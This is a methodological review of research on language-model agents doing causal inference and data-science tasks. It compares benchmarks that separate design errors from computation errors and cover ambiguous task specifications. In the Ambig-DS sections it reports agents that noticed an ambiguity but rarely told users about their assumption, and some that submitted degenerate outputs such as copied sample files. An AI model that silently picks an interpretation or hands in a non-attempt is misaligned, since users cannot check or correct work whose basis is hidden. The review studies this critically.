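A single score for the final estimate can't distinguish a bad design from a bad calculation. Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026), in *CausalReasoningBenchmark*, therefore score the two separately. Their benchmark, developed at Stanford, has 174 queries about 139 real datasets. They took 120 of the queries from 73 published papers, mostly in political science, and the other 54 from three textbooks. The queries cover four main designs:

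- Difference-in-differences (67 queries) compares the change over time in a group that received a treatment with the change in a group that didn't. It assumes that both would otherwise have followed parallel trends.
- Regression discontinuity (44 queries) compares cases just above and just below a threshold, such as candidates who narrowly won or narrowly lost an election.
- Conditional exogeneity (40 queries) compares treated and untreated cases after adjusting for the variables that affect both the treatment and the outcome.
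- Instrumental variables (22 queries) relies on something close to random that changes the treatment and affects the outcome in no other way.

The remaining query is about a randomised trial.

For each query, a model must return a specification of the design and an estimate with a standard error. Software compares the specification with an answer key. The design name, treatment, outcome and causal quantity (the average effect for a particular population) must all match. The controls must include every variable the key lists as necessary and none it lists as bad, such as homework in the tutoring example. Each design also has its own fields, such as the threshold or the instrument. A specification is fully correct only if it passes every check.

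Sawarni and colleagues tested one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.3, with reasoning switched on. They uploaded each dataset to a Python code interpreter and told the model to inspect the data and run code to compute the estimate.

| Part of the specification | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Design | 81.0 |
| Causal quantity | 74.7 |
| Treatment | 87.4 |
| Outcome | 96.0 |
| Controls | 70.7 |
| Fields specific to the design | 90.8 |
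| Everything | 37.9 |

The last row may understate the quality of the estimates. The median error was 13.5%, and 83.3% of the estimates fell inside the reference estimate's 95% confidence interval. In 79.3% of queries, the model's result and the reference agreed on whether the effect differed significantly from zero. Only two of the 174 results were significant in the opposite direction.

Sawarni and colleagues conclude that the model is limited by the finer points of research design, not by computation. The fall from 81% to 38% can't establish this by itself. A specification contains only names and labels, so an arithmetic error can't make it wrong, and a model that was very bad at arithmetic could show the same fall. Evidence about computation has to come from the estimates. At most 29 of them fell outside the reference interval, and some of those presumably came from bad designs. That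 supports the conclusion for a model with an interpreter, but without a no-tools condition, we can't tell how much the interpreter helped.

### How much of the gap is strict marking

GPT-5.3 named the right design in 141 queries and got the whole specification right in 66. In the other 75 of those 141 queries, some other part of the specification didn't match the key.

In 28 of these, all of them regression-discontinuity queries, the model labelled the causal quantity a local average treatment effect (LATE), while the answer key labels it a conditional average treatment effect (CATE). A LATE is usually the average effect on the people whose treatment an instrument changes. A CATE is the average effect on cases that share some characteristic, here being at the threshold. Sawarni and colleagues attribute the model's label to confusion with instrumental variables.

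The label makes no difference to the calculation when the threshold fully decides who receives the treatment. The general formula for the effect at a threshold is:

effect = (jump in the average outcome) / (jump in the share treated)

If nobody below the threshold is treated and everybody above it is, the share treated jumps by 1, so dividing by it changes nothing. The average effect on those whose treatment depends on the threshold then equals the average effect on everyone at the threshold. One of the queries asks about the incumbency advantage in Japanese elections, where a narrow win makes a candidate the incumbent. Many economists would call that effect local too. The specification must also name the threshold, so a reader would know which effect the model meant.

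If the label was the only mistake in all 28 queries, accepting it would raise the share of fully correct specifications from 37.9% to 54.0% and shrink the gap from 43 points to 27. In another seven queries, the model omitted "conditional" from a conditional LATE, and accepting those as well would raise the share to at most 58.0%. The true figure is probably lower because some of these specifications may also have named the wrong treatment. Wrong controls were rarely the problem, since the published breakdown implies that only one of the 39 failed regression-discontinuity specifications had them.

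Strict marking therefore accounts for up to about half of the gap. Leaving out the regression-discontinuity queries gives a similar result. On the other 130 queries, the model named the right design 76% of the time and got everything right 47% of the time.

Many of the remaining errors are more serious. In two queries about whether quotas for women in parliament change spending on public health, the model used no controls, although the answer key requires controls for five country characteristics, including level of democracy and trade. Another query is about whether growing up with sisters affects men's attitudes to gender roles. Families with many daughters may differ in other ways, so the original study used the sex of the next-younger sibling, which is close to random, as an instrument. The model didn't find the instrument and compared the men directly. Queries that needed an instrument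 had the largest median error in the estimate, at 50.1%.

One repeated mistake also affects the figure for broad designs. In 24 queries, the model described an observational study as a randomised trial, apparently because the question used the word "assignment". All 24 come from a textbook collection about home visits to young children. They make up most of the 33 errors in naming the design but, like variants of a single GSM8K template, they aren't independent evidence. Excluding them, the model named the right design 94% of the time and got everything right 44% of the time, a wider gap than in the full set.

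Failed specifications often came with reasonable estimates. About 145 estimates fell inside the reference interval, but only 66 specifications were fully correct, so at least about 79 of the 108 failed specifications had estimates inside the interval. Some of these specifications were probably defensible alternatives to the key, which accepts only one specification per query. Others may have been wrong, with estimates that fell inside a wide interval by luck.

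The published results don't include the number of bad estimates that came with a good specification, which is the most direct measure of computation failures. Even that count would need careful interpretation, because identification and estimation don't correspond exactly to framing and computation. In a regression discontinuity, for example, the analyst must decide how close to the threshold a case must be to be included. This choice is part of framing, but the benchmark scores it only through the estimate, and two sensible choices can give different estimates.

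### When most of the failures are broken programs

*CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) found a very different pattern of failures. The researchers gave seven models 100 simulated scenarios that called for difference-in-differences, instrumental variables, regression discontinuity or an event study, which measures how an outcome such as a share price moves around an event. For each scenario, the model received the question, a description of the data and a preview of the file, and had to write a complete R program in a single reply. The researchers ran the program and counted its answer as right if it was within 50% of a reference estimate computed from the same data.

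| Model | Right | Ran but wrong | No code, or code that didn't run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 72 | 4 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 62 | 16 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| o3 | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32 | 0 | 68 |
| Kimi | 10 | 35 | 55 |
| Total | 360 | 66 | 274 |

Of the 340 failures, 274 produced no working program, either because the program failed to run (230) or because the reply contained no code (44). In about four out of five failures with code, the program gave no result from which to judge the framing, so an evaluator would have been wrong to assume that these were framing failures.

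The limits of the test caused some of these failures. Replies could be no longer than 4,096 tokens, and Gemini's reached that limit in 55 of 100 scenarios. Gemini produced 43 of the 44 replies without code, but all 32 of its programs that ran gave the right answer. Missing software also caused failures. When Zhang and colleagues added two more models, they first ran the programs on a system that lacked some of the R packages available in the original test. After they installed eleven packages, the same code gave 34 right answers instead of 16 for Qwen3-235B, and 54 instead of 42 for DeepSeek-V4.

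The 66 programs that ran but gave a wrong result are closer to the failures an evaluator hopes to find with a code interpreter. In an earlier trial of the benchmark, GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model both estimated an effect of 5.075, but the reference value was 1.428. Both had applied a standard regression-discontinuity routine to a restricted range of the data, which left about 21 useful observations. The code ran without crashing, and its output looked like an ordinary result.

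The number of working programs with wrong results depends heavily on the scoring. Zhang and colleagues revised their scoring three times after collecting most of the answers, and the share of working programs counted as wrong fell from 56.1% to 33.1% and then to 15.5%. They first compared each answer with the effect built into the simulation, which can differ from the best estimate in a finite sample. Under that rule, about 239 working programs would have counted as wrong, almost as many as the 274 cases without a working program. The 50% tolerance also hides errors, since lowering it to 10% raises the number of wrong results from working programs from 66 to 116.

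### Why the two studies point in different directions

The two studies differ in several ways that affect which failures they can detect.

| | Sawarni and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues, 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Real studies and textbook examples | Simulated |
| Models | GPT-5.3 | Seven, most of them older or weaker |
| Code | Python, run while the model works | R, written in one reply and run afterwards |
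| Main failure counted | Specification differs from the key | No estimate within 50% of the reference |

The scoring explains part of the contrast, because each method rarely detects the kind of failure that the other detects most often. In Sawarni and colleagues' test, a program that crashes doesn't lower the specification score. In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, a poor choice of controls goes undetected if the estimate is still within 50% of the reference.

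The mix of wrong results and programs that didn't run also varied by model. Claude Opus 4.6 had equal numbers of each, while Claude Sonnet 4 had 1 wrong result and 49 programs that didn't run. Testing only the strongest model would have made execution failures look much less important.

The chance to fix errors probably makes the largest difference. With an interactive interpreter, a model can find that a package is missing and use another, which it can't do if it has to write everything in one reply. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of a second attempt on 136 failed answers from GPT-5, o3 and Kimi. They told the model that its program had failed or its estimate was wrong, and let it try once more without showing it the error message. GPT-5 corrected 18 of its 28 failures, o3 corrected 15 of 42, and Kimi corrected 8 of 66. GPT-5 fixed two-thirds of its programs that hadn't run, so it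 evidently could frame those problems well enough to pass.

Of the 41 successful corrections, 32 kept the same type of statistical routine and fixed something else, such as the syntax or the name of a variable. This suggests that a second attempt mostly repairs code, but the count is only a rough guide because a model can change its control variables without changing the routine.

A program that doesn't run can also hide a framing failure. In a later experiment with harder tasks, Zhang and colleagues did show models the error message. Of the programs that had not run on any dataset, 22.9% then got at least one dataset right. Many of the others ran after the repair but still gave wrong answers. The 274 failures in the first test are therefore best treated as unclassified, not as evidence that the models understood the questions.

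### Supplying the design instead of the calculator

Evaluators normally supply the computation and see which failures remain. Zhang and colleagues also did the reverse and supplied the study design. They gave nine models descriptions of 23 published studies, and each model had to commit to a design before it saw any data. The model then received the structure of a simulated dataset, but not the values, and wrote a Python program to carry out its design on 20 versions of the data. In the comparison condition, the researchers gave the model a reference design to use instead of its own.

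The models matched both the reference estimate and its standard error in 15.0% of cases with their own designs and 51.5% with the reference design. In the 66 model-study pairs where programs ran in both conditions, the share rose from 35.9% to 98.5%. This second comparison excludes tasks on which a program failed to run, so it probably favours easier tasks and stronger models. But it suggests that models with the right design and working code rarely got the number wrong. Programs that didn't run probably account for most of the 48.5% of cases that still failed with the reference design.

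This is good evidence that both the design and the code matter, though the experiment can't measure precisely how much each contributed to the failures. The reference also specified which units and standard error formula to use, so it supplied more than a design. Some code failed to run because the test allowed only three libraries beyond standard Python. GPT-4o broke the output rules in the same way every time and never produced a usable result with its own designs.

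Claude models had helped to write the reference designs, and the two Claude models in the test benefited most from them. Without those two, the score still rose from 9.3% to 39.4%. Zhang and colleagues later added six new studies, but on the two most recent, only the Claude models improved. A reference written by one family of models may suit that family's way of coding.

The score for the models' designs depended heavily on how strictly they were graded. Zhang and colleagues had AI agents compare 187 of the designs with the references. The agents didn't know which model had written each design. At first, only 23 designs (12.3%) had no critical mismatch. The number rose to 55 when the researchers dropped a field about how to calculate uncertainty, which none of the descriptions had specified. It rose to 140 (74.9%) when they also removed other mismatches that a model couldn't have avoided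 with the information it had, such as a choice mentioned only in a footnote of the original paper.

The designs were the same throughout. Zhang and colleagues don't rely on how high the final score is, because they made these corrections after reading the verdicts, but the corrections seem reasonable. Nobody has published a similar review of the 38% in Sawarni and colleagues' test. The original researchers may also have had reasons, not given in the description, for choosing some of the controls that GPT-5.3 left out.

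### Direct answers, code and one round of debugging

Neither study compares the same model with and without code on the same causal questions. Du and colleagues do this in their benchmark, CausalPitfalls, which covers 15 common mistakes in causal analysis, such as the reversal in the drug example. Each has five simulated datasets and five versions of the question. They tested ten models in two ways:

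- Direct prompting: the model receives the question and the raw data as text and has to answer without code.
- Code-assisted prompting: the model receives the question, the column names and ten sample rows, and writes a Python program. The researchers run it on the full dataset, show the model its program and the results, and ask for an answer.

In a third version, a model whose program crashes receives the error message and can correct the program once. GPT-4o marked all the answers against a detailed rubric. The table gives the average percentage of the available marks for five of the models.

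| Model | Direct | With code | With code and debugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 14.43 | 7.65 | 17.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.86 | 12.86 | 19.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.36 | 31.80 | 33.30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.24 | 37.32 | 37.98 |
| o4-mini | 40.72 | 43.03 | 45.15 |

The first two columns show that Mistral-7B scored lower with code than when it answered directly, probably because its programs crashed rather than because it reasoned worse about causes. In the third column, where it had one chance to fix a crash, its score more than doubled and slightly exceeded its direct-answer score. Debugging added less than one point for GPT-4.1, whose programs crashed less often. Debugging can't help with a program that runs but carries out the wrong analysis, because the model gets a second chance only after an error.

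The benefit of code also varied by task. On the task about the reversal between groups, GPT-4.1's score rose from 25.7% to 62.3% with code, and o4-mini's rose from 46.9% to 76.0%. Each dataset has more than 500 rows, so a model reading them as text would struggle to count recoveries in every subgroup. On the task of identifying which of two variables causes the other, o4-mini's score fell from 40.8% to 22.6% with code. Computation is not the only difference between the conditions. Direct prompting shows the model every row, while code-assisted prompting gives it a second turn to interpret the results.

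Du and colleagues also varied how the questions were worded while keeping the interpreter. The easiest version of a question names the variable to adjust for and tells the model to check for a reversal. The hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome. With code, GPT-4.1's score fell from 57.8% on the easiest versions to 19.7% on the hardest. The data and the necessary calculation were the same, so the fall seems to show how much the model depended on being told what to calculate.

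Marking could also explain some of this fall. The easiest version asks for adjusted rates, confidence intervals and a recommendation, and the rubric gives marks for naming the confounding variable and explaining why the overall figures are misleading. A model could reach the right conclusion on the hardest version and lose marks for leaving out an explanation it wasn't asked for. Three doctoral students in statistics re-marked 150 of the answers, and their marks differed from GPT-4o's by an average of 11% of the maximum. That supports using GPT-4o as a marker, but the students and GPT-4o followed the same rubric. When a question's wording allows several reasonable analyses, a rubric can't settle which one the writer wanted.

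### Newer models and harder data

The models in CausalPitfalls are now old, and some newer ones do much better at judging which questions the data can answer. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests this with simulated data and matching stories. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and the researcher wants to know whether irrigation erodes the soil. How easily water passes through the soil affects both the decision to irrigate and the erosion, but nobody has measured it, so no choice of controls among the recorded variables can make the comparison between irrigated and unirrigated land fair. The data cannot support an answer to some questions, and a model scores on those only if it declines to answer.

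All the models could run code in an isolated environment. On tasks with a definite right or wrong answer, including those where the model should decline, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1% and GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, scored 72.8%, though each run had only about 34 such tasks. Their median errors on numerical tasks were almost the same, at 0.084 and 0.080 on the benchmark's scale. Two models can therefore be equally good at estimation but differ widely in judging what to estimate. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 68.6%, but its provider's safety filters blocked some of the tasks, which is neither a framing failure nor a computation failure.

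Leban and colleagues can also make the data harder to analyse without changing the causal question. They replace a variable with several noisy measurements and give its true value for only a few rows. The model then has to reconstruct the variable before estimating anything, but the correct design stays the same. If a model does worse on the noisy version, the extra failures must come from handling the data. Removing hints, by contrast, makes the design harder to choose without changing the data. An evaluator who varied both could separate design errors from data-handling errors much better than by adding an interpreter alone.

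Whether code helps can depend on the number of turns. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) let models request data or run experiments on a simulated system before answering causal questions. Models had four turns in total, so each turn spent on code left one fewer for collecting evidence. Access to code raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy from 64% to 77%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 80% to 61% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 53% to 19%. When the researchers limited the amount of data instead of the number of turns, access to code improved performance on decision tasks for eight of the nine models tested, by an average of 7.3 points.

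## Data-science tasks with an unstated objective

A data-science competition normally specifies which column of a table to predict and how predictions are scored. In ordinary work, a client may supply data and a rough goal and leave the analyst to settle the rest. A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and debugs code over many turns. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Martell and colleagues, 2026) tested how these agents cope when a task leaves out either the column to predict or the scoring method. The researchers took fully specified tasks, removed one piece of information from each, and kept the agent's tools and the scoring program the same.

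Ambig-DS varies the framing of a task directly. The agent has the same interpreter for both versions, so if it scores lower on one, arithmetic is an unlikely reason. Ambig-DS scores only how well the agent's predictions match answers it hasn't seen, whereas Du and colleagues' test of reworded causal questions relied on a marking rubric.

### Hiding the scoring rule or the target

The Objective suite has 61 tasks from MLE-bench, a collection of machine-learning competitions. Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote each task description to replace the scoring rule with a phrase like "a standard evaluation procedure", and nothing else changed.

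The scoring rule affects what an agent should submit. In one task, the agent predicts which requests for a free pizza succeeded. The original rule compares every successful request with every unsuccessful one and measures how often the successful one has the higher predicted probability, counting ties as half. If a model gives two successful requests 0.9 and 0.4, and two unsuccessful ones 0.3 and 0.1, all four pairs are in the right order and it scores 1. If it rounds those predictions to 1, 0, 0 and 0, two pairs are tied and it scores 0.75. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was not given the rule, it submitted only zeros and ones, and its score on the benchmark's scale fell from 0.589 to 0.340. When it could ask about the rule, it scored 0.609.

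The Target suite hides which column to predict in 51 tasks from DSBench, a set of modelling problems based on tables. This required the researchers to change the data as well as the description. They renamed the true target `val_1` or `val_2`, added a decoy under the other name, and gave the remaining columns neutral labels. To make the decoy, they combined several columns that were only weakly related to the target into a score for each row, sorted the rows by this score, and assigned them the target's own values in that order. They then added noise to make the decoy about as predictable as the target.

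Language models and human reviewers checked that each ambiguous task had at least two plausible readings and that nothing in the prompt or data revealed the intended one. They also checked that the choice of reading would change what a competent analyst did, and that the rest of the task was intact. They kept 112 of 149 candidates. Stoisser and colleagues also tried six ways of guessing the true target, which were right 49 to 63% of the time. None did significantly better than chance, but a test on only 51 tasks could have missed a modest clue.

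### One pair: forecasting bike rentals

In one of the Target tasks, the agent forecasts hourly bike rentals from the date and weather. The original training table has columns for casual riders, registered riders and their total, `count`. The description specifies `count` as the value to predict. In the ambiguous version, `count` is renamed `val_1`, the decoy is `val_2`, the two rider columns are gone, and the description specifies only a predicted "value".

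Gemini 3 Flash assumed that `val_1` and `val_2` were the casual and registered riders from the original competition. It added them, trained a model to predict the sum and submitted a valid file. It scored 0.692, compared with 0.937 both on the full version and when it could ask a question.

The agent seems to have filled the gap from memory. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, found a similar tendency in agents that write research reports. When a question left out details, the agents' searches drew less on the user's words and more on what the model had learned in training.

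The data also contradicted Gemini's guess. The two columns contain exactly the same values in a different order, which would be very unlikely for separate counts of two kinds of rider, and their sum is on average twice the true target. Summing them was therefore a more obvious mistake than choosing `val_2`, which nothing in the task ruled out.

### Scores on the full and ambiguous versions

Stoisser and colleagues tested five agents under three conditions: the full task, the ambiguous task, and the ambiguous task with a chance to ask one question before modelling. In the third condition, Claude Haiku 4.6 had the missing information and answered only what the agent asked. Scores range from 0 to 1, and a run without a valid submission scores 0. The two suites use different scales, so their scores aren't comparable.

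| Agent | Target: full | Target: ambiguous | Target: could ask | Objective: full | Objective: ambiguous | Objective: could ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
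| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

Every agent did significantly worse on the ambiguous versions of both suites. The neutral column labels in the Target suite seem to have had little effect on modelling. When agents could ask a question, the columns still had those labels, yet both Gemini agents chose the intended target 96% of the time and scored within 0.04 of their results on the full tasks.

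The researchers also sorted the runs by whether the agent followed the intended framing, followed a plausible alternative, produced an invalid submission, or ran out of time. The Objective suite has a further category, degenerate, for submissions with no real attempt at a model, such as a copied sample file or the same prediction in every row. The table gives the percentages for the ambiguous tasks when agents couldn't ask questions.

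| Suite and agent | Intended | Alternative | Degenerate | Invalid | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, Gemini 3 Flash | 43 | 43 | – | 6 | 8 |
| Target, GPT-5.4 Nano | 47 | 47 | – | 4 | 2 |
| Target, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26 | 59 | – | 8 | 8 |
| Target, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 39 | – | 4 | 2 |
| Target, GPT-5.4 | 27 | 63 | – | 6 | 4 |
| Objective, Gemini 3 Flash | 75 | 5 | 11 | 7 | 2 |
| Objective, GPT-5.4 Nano | 38 | 13 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
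| Objective, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54 | 18 | 21 | 5 | 2 |
| Objective, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 13 | 33 | 2 | 2 |
| Objective, GPT-5.4 | 72 | 11 | 8 | 5 | 4 |

The 39 to 63% of Target runs that followed an alternative framing are weaker evidence of the agents' ability than they seem, because an agent that picks one of two equally plausible columns will be wrong about half the time, however capable it is. The true target was `val_1` in 31 of the 51 tasks, so always choosing `val_1` would have been right 61% of the time, more often than any of the agents. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than chance, perhaps because they sometimes built a third target, as Gemini 3 Flash did with the bike rentals.

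Stoisser and colleagues count both alternative and degenerate runs in the Objective suite as silent failures, for a rate of 16 to 62%. But the missing scoring rule probably didn't cause most of the degenerate runs. When agents could ask questions, alternative runs fell to 3% or less, while degenerate runs hardly changed for four of the five agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced degenerate runs on 33% of tasks whether or not it could ask, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 improved much, from 21% to 5%. The rate of alternative runs, 5 to 18%, is a better estimate of how often an agent built a real model for the wrong objective.

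### Noticing the gap and mentioning it

An agent might miss an ambiguity, or notice it and carry on. To tell these apart, Stoisser and colleagues had a language model read each agent's working and final message. On the Target tasks, Gemini 3 Flash explicitly noted the ambiguity in its working in 64% of runs, compared with 30% for GPT-5.4 and none for GPT-5.4 Nano. Yet no agent presented its choice as an assumption the user could change in more than 4% of its final messages. On the Objective tasks, no agent explicitly noted the missing rule in any run.

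"Silent" is a little strong for some of the Target runs. Gemini 3 Flash named its chosen target in 75% of its final messages, and GPT-5.4 did so in about two-thirds, so an attentive user could have spotted the problem in those runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 named its choice in only 12%.

Whether agents asked a question depended heavily on the instructions. When told they could ask, they did so on 79 to 100% of the ambiguous tasks, but most also asked on the majority of the fully specified ones. Stoisser and colleagues then told them to ask only if they couldn't settle the matter from the prompt and data, and warned of a penalty for unnecessary questions. Under these instructions, GPT-5.4 asked on 33% of the ambiguous Target tasks and none of the ambiguous Objective tasks.

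Under the stricter instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked on 94% of the ambiguous Target tasks, 70% of the ambiguous Objective tasks and none of the full tasks. The researchers' conclusion that agents can't reliably tell when to ask is therefore too broad for this model.

Newer models still rarely ask users questions in other settings. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users. On information tasks, where users left out the most requirements, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%. Across all tasks and models, only 24% of questions were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something already stated.

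### When another reading is not a mistake

In the Objective suite of Ambig-DS, only the task description changes, so the fall in scores must come from the missing information. Comparisons with and without an interpreter lack this control, since an interpreter can also affect how a model sets up a problem. However, not every alternative framing is a failure of reasoning. Stoisser and colleagues treat the intended framing as a scoring convention, and expect an agent to recognise that the task is unclear and ask, not to guess the framing.

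In the main ambiguous condition, however, the agent had nobody to ask, and the Target prompt included the instruction "You must run the code yourself and produce the file". An agent that chose a column and submitted predictions was following its instructions. It could still have stated its assumption, which a user would have good reason to want, but the score didn't measure this. A failure may therefore come from the question, or from the agent not pointing out the ambiguity, even if the agent reasoned well about the interpretation it chose.

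Blaming the agent is even harder to justify when a task has an unstated rule. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave newer agents full and incomplete versions of 48 computer tasks. Making the goal ambiguous reduced success from 76.5% to 25.0%, partly because nobody answered the agents' questions and a run that stopped to ask counted as unfinished. When the researchers left out the restrictions on what agents could do, the agents finished 77.5% of the tasks but succeeded on none, because every finished run broke an unstated restriction.

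Competent analysts can also disagree without anyone hiding information. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude agents independently test the same six hypotheses on ten years of trading data for one fund. The middle half of the agents' estimates of the change in trading volume spanned 10.69 percentage points a year. Whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variation. Agents that chose the same measure calculated similar results, with the middle half of their estimates spanning no more than 0.25 points. Both measures are legitimate, so an answer key that accepted only one would mark many sound analyses as failures.

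Analyses can reach different conclusions even when the quantity to estimate is specified. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) specified it in advance and used an AI auditor to remove invalid analyses, about a third of the total. On a question about television news and political views, the remaining analyses still differed on the direction of the effect.

### Checking that a task has one correct reading

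An evaluator must show that each task had one correct reading before treating the remaining failures as framing failures. In the invented example with 100 tasks, 12 framing failures remained after other causes were set aside, but that count assumed every question was clear. If four of those 12 tasks had two reasonable readings, only eight failures would be evidence of poor framing.

Many existing tests may not meet this condition. *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (Gomm, Wolff and Hulsebos, 2025) examined 15 sets of questions about data tables and found that only a small share had a single reading that an evaluator could verify. The share was especially low for complex analysis, the kind of task for which evaluators most often supply code. Even "What is the average summer temperature in Copenhagen?" doesn't specify which years to include or which dates count as summer. Gomm and colleagues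 recommend using only unambiguous questions to test whether a system calculates correctly, and scoring its choice of interpretation separately.

An agent may happen to choose the intended reading of an ambiguous question, so ambiguity doesn't always cause a failure. In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) audited 660 columns that an agent had got wrong when building data tables, and attributed 32 (4.8%) to ambiguous descriptions. One called for the number of matches a football team won in "the 2010 season", which could mean 2009/10, 2010/11 or the calendar year. In another 30 columns, they judged the answer key to be wrong. Three engineers independently worked out those 30 columns and agreed with each other only 57.8% of the time on average, so many of these descriptions probably had no single reading either. Together, the two groups make up 9.4% of the failures.

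That share depends on which errors the auditors attributed to the agent. For example, they blamed it for reading "winnings" as races won instead of points earned, although a reasonable person might do the same. A larger group of 156 columns contained correct answers in a form the checker rejected, such as 0.0441 instead of 4.41%. Correcting the checker and removing the 30 unreliable columns raised the agent's success rate from 22.66% to 32.51%, with the ambiguous columns still in the test.

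Trial runs can help find unclear tasks. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from tasks and ran agents on each version several times. If every run failed but ended in the same state, a language model checked whether the agents had correctly completed a different task. For example, "Find me all users" is a clear request even if the original asked only for users aged 18 to 34. The researchers excluded such cases because the agents had done what the new wording asked. But agreement between runs isn't enough to show that a question is clear, because copies of one model may share a default assumption.

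An evaluator can also rerun the failed tasks with the intended reading spelled out. If the agent then succeeds, it could do the work, and the original failure came from the wording or from how the agent read it. To tell which, the evaluator can give the original question to several people who haven't seen the answer key. If they all choose the intended reading, the evaluator can reasonably call the agent's answer a framing failure.

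## The cost of the tool-calling interface

A model can get a clear question wrong because of the tool. It can fail at the interface, for example by writing a badly formed call, and the instructions for a calculator or an interpreter can also change how it reasons. An evaluator who overlooks either effect will blame how the model framed the problem.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, tried to measure how much the tool-calling interface hurts performance. (They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who built CausalVerify.) They took 500 word problems from GSM8K and made four more versions of each by adding sentences that gave background, restated the facts, described similar events involving other people, or repeated vague hearsay. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the solver must find the total,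 72. One added sentence is about Marcus, who sold clips to different customers last summer.

Three models answered all 2,500 questions, once by reasoning in words and once with a calculator. The table gives the percentage they got right.

| Model | Original problems, in words | Original problems, with calculator | All five versions, in words | All five versions, with calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
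| GPT-4.1-mini | 93.20 | 75.40 | 90.72 | 76.60 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.00 | 77.60 | 91.40 | 75.76 |
| Qwen3-4B | 91.00 | 51.20 | 85.44 | 52.08 |

All three models did much worse with the calculator, and they lost more on the original problems, which contain no distracting text, than on the altered ones. GPT-4.1-mini lost 17.8 points on the originals and an average of 13.2 on the other four versions. The calculator, or the instructions that came with it, must have caused most of the loss. These figures don't support Zhang and colleagues' claim that distracting text exposes the weakness.

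### Four conditions between plain reasoning and a working tool

To find out where the points went, Zhang and colleagues added the parts of the tool one at a time:

1. Plain reasoning: the model works through the problem in words, with no tool.
2. Tool-style format: the prompt follows the format of a tool-calling prompt, but there is still no tool.
3. Dummy tool: the model can call the calculator, but the reply contains nothing useful.
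4. Working tool: the calculator returns real results.

| Model | Plain reasoning (%) | Tool-style format (%) | Dummy tool (%) | Working tool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.72 | 86.76 | 48.84 | 76.60 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.40 | 78.56 | 50.92 | 75.76 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.44 | 84.84 | 30.64 | 52.08 |

The total change is the sum of the three steps:

working − plain = (working − dummy) + (dummy − format) + (format − plain)

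For GPT-4.1-mini, this gives:

27.76 − 37.92 − 3.96 = −14.12

On this reading, real results from the calculator added 27.76 points, but the rules for calling it took away 37.92 and the format another 3.96. As with Tong and colleagues' equation, the steps always add up to the overall difference, so the match doesn't confirm that each step measures what its name suggests.

The dummy tool returns no results, but the prompt told the model to use the calculator for all arithmetic and not to compute anything in its head. A model that obeyed had no permitted way to finish the problem. Part of the 37.92-point fall therefore probably comes from the missing results, not from the effort of calling a tool. A working calculator recovers that part, so including it inflates the measured cost of the interface and the measured benefit of the calculator equally.

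Comparing the tool-style format directly with the working tool avoids the problem. At this combined step, GPT-4.1-mini lost 10.16 points and Qwen3-4B lost 32.76, but Qwen3-32B lost only 2.80. Zhang and colleagues identify the calling rules as the largest source of loss for all three models, but for Qwen3-32B the format appears to cause a larger loss, at 12.84 points.

### Most of the failures were not failures without the tool

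The published percentages are enough to work out the paired outcomes for GPT-4.1-mini.

| | Right with calculator | Wrong with calculator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in words | 1,860 | 408 | 2,268 |
| Wrong in words | 55 | 177 | 232 |
| Total | 1,915 | 585 | 2,500 |

Of the 585 questions the model failed in the second column, it had solved 408 in words. Only 177, or 30.3%, were failures in both conditions. An evaluator who assumed that the calculator had removed all computation failures would call all 585 framing failures and misattribute most of them. This would put the rate of framing failures at 23.4%, although the model failed only about 7% of the questions in both conditions.

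Even 177 is only an approximate count of framing failures. On some of these questions, the model may have made an arithmetic slip when working in words and broken a calling rule when using the tool. Some of the 408 may also have been lucky successes, since the model attempted each question only once per condition.

Reading the transcripts might not have corrected the mistake. Zhang and colleagues used software to sort the 585 failures by symptom. In 63 of them, the model had followed a coherent but wrong plan, which is by definition a framing failure. Yet the model had solved 46 of these 63 problems in words, so it could frame those 46 but framed them badly when it had to use the calculator.

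Another 120 failures were labelled as relying on irrelevant sentences, and the model had solved 75 of those when it reasoned in words. This label is less reliable because, in the versions that restate the facts, a model lost marks for evidence if it cited a true restatement instead of the original sentence. When GPT-4.1-mini reasoned in words on those versions, it scored only 26% for its choice of evidence but answered 89.8% of them correctly.

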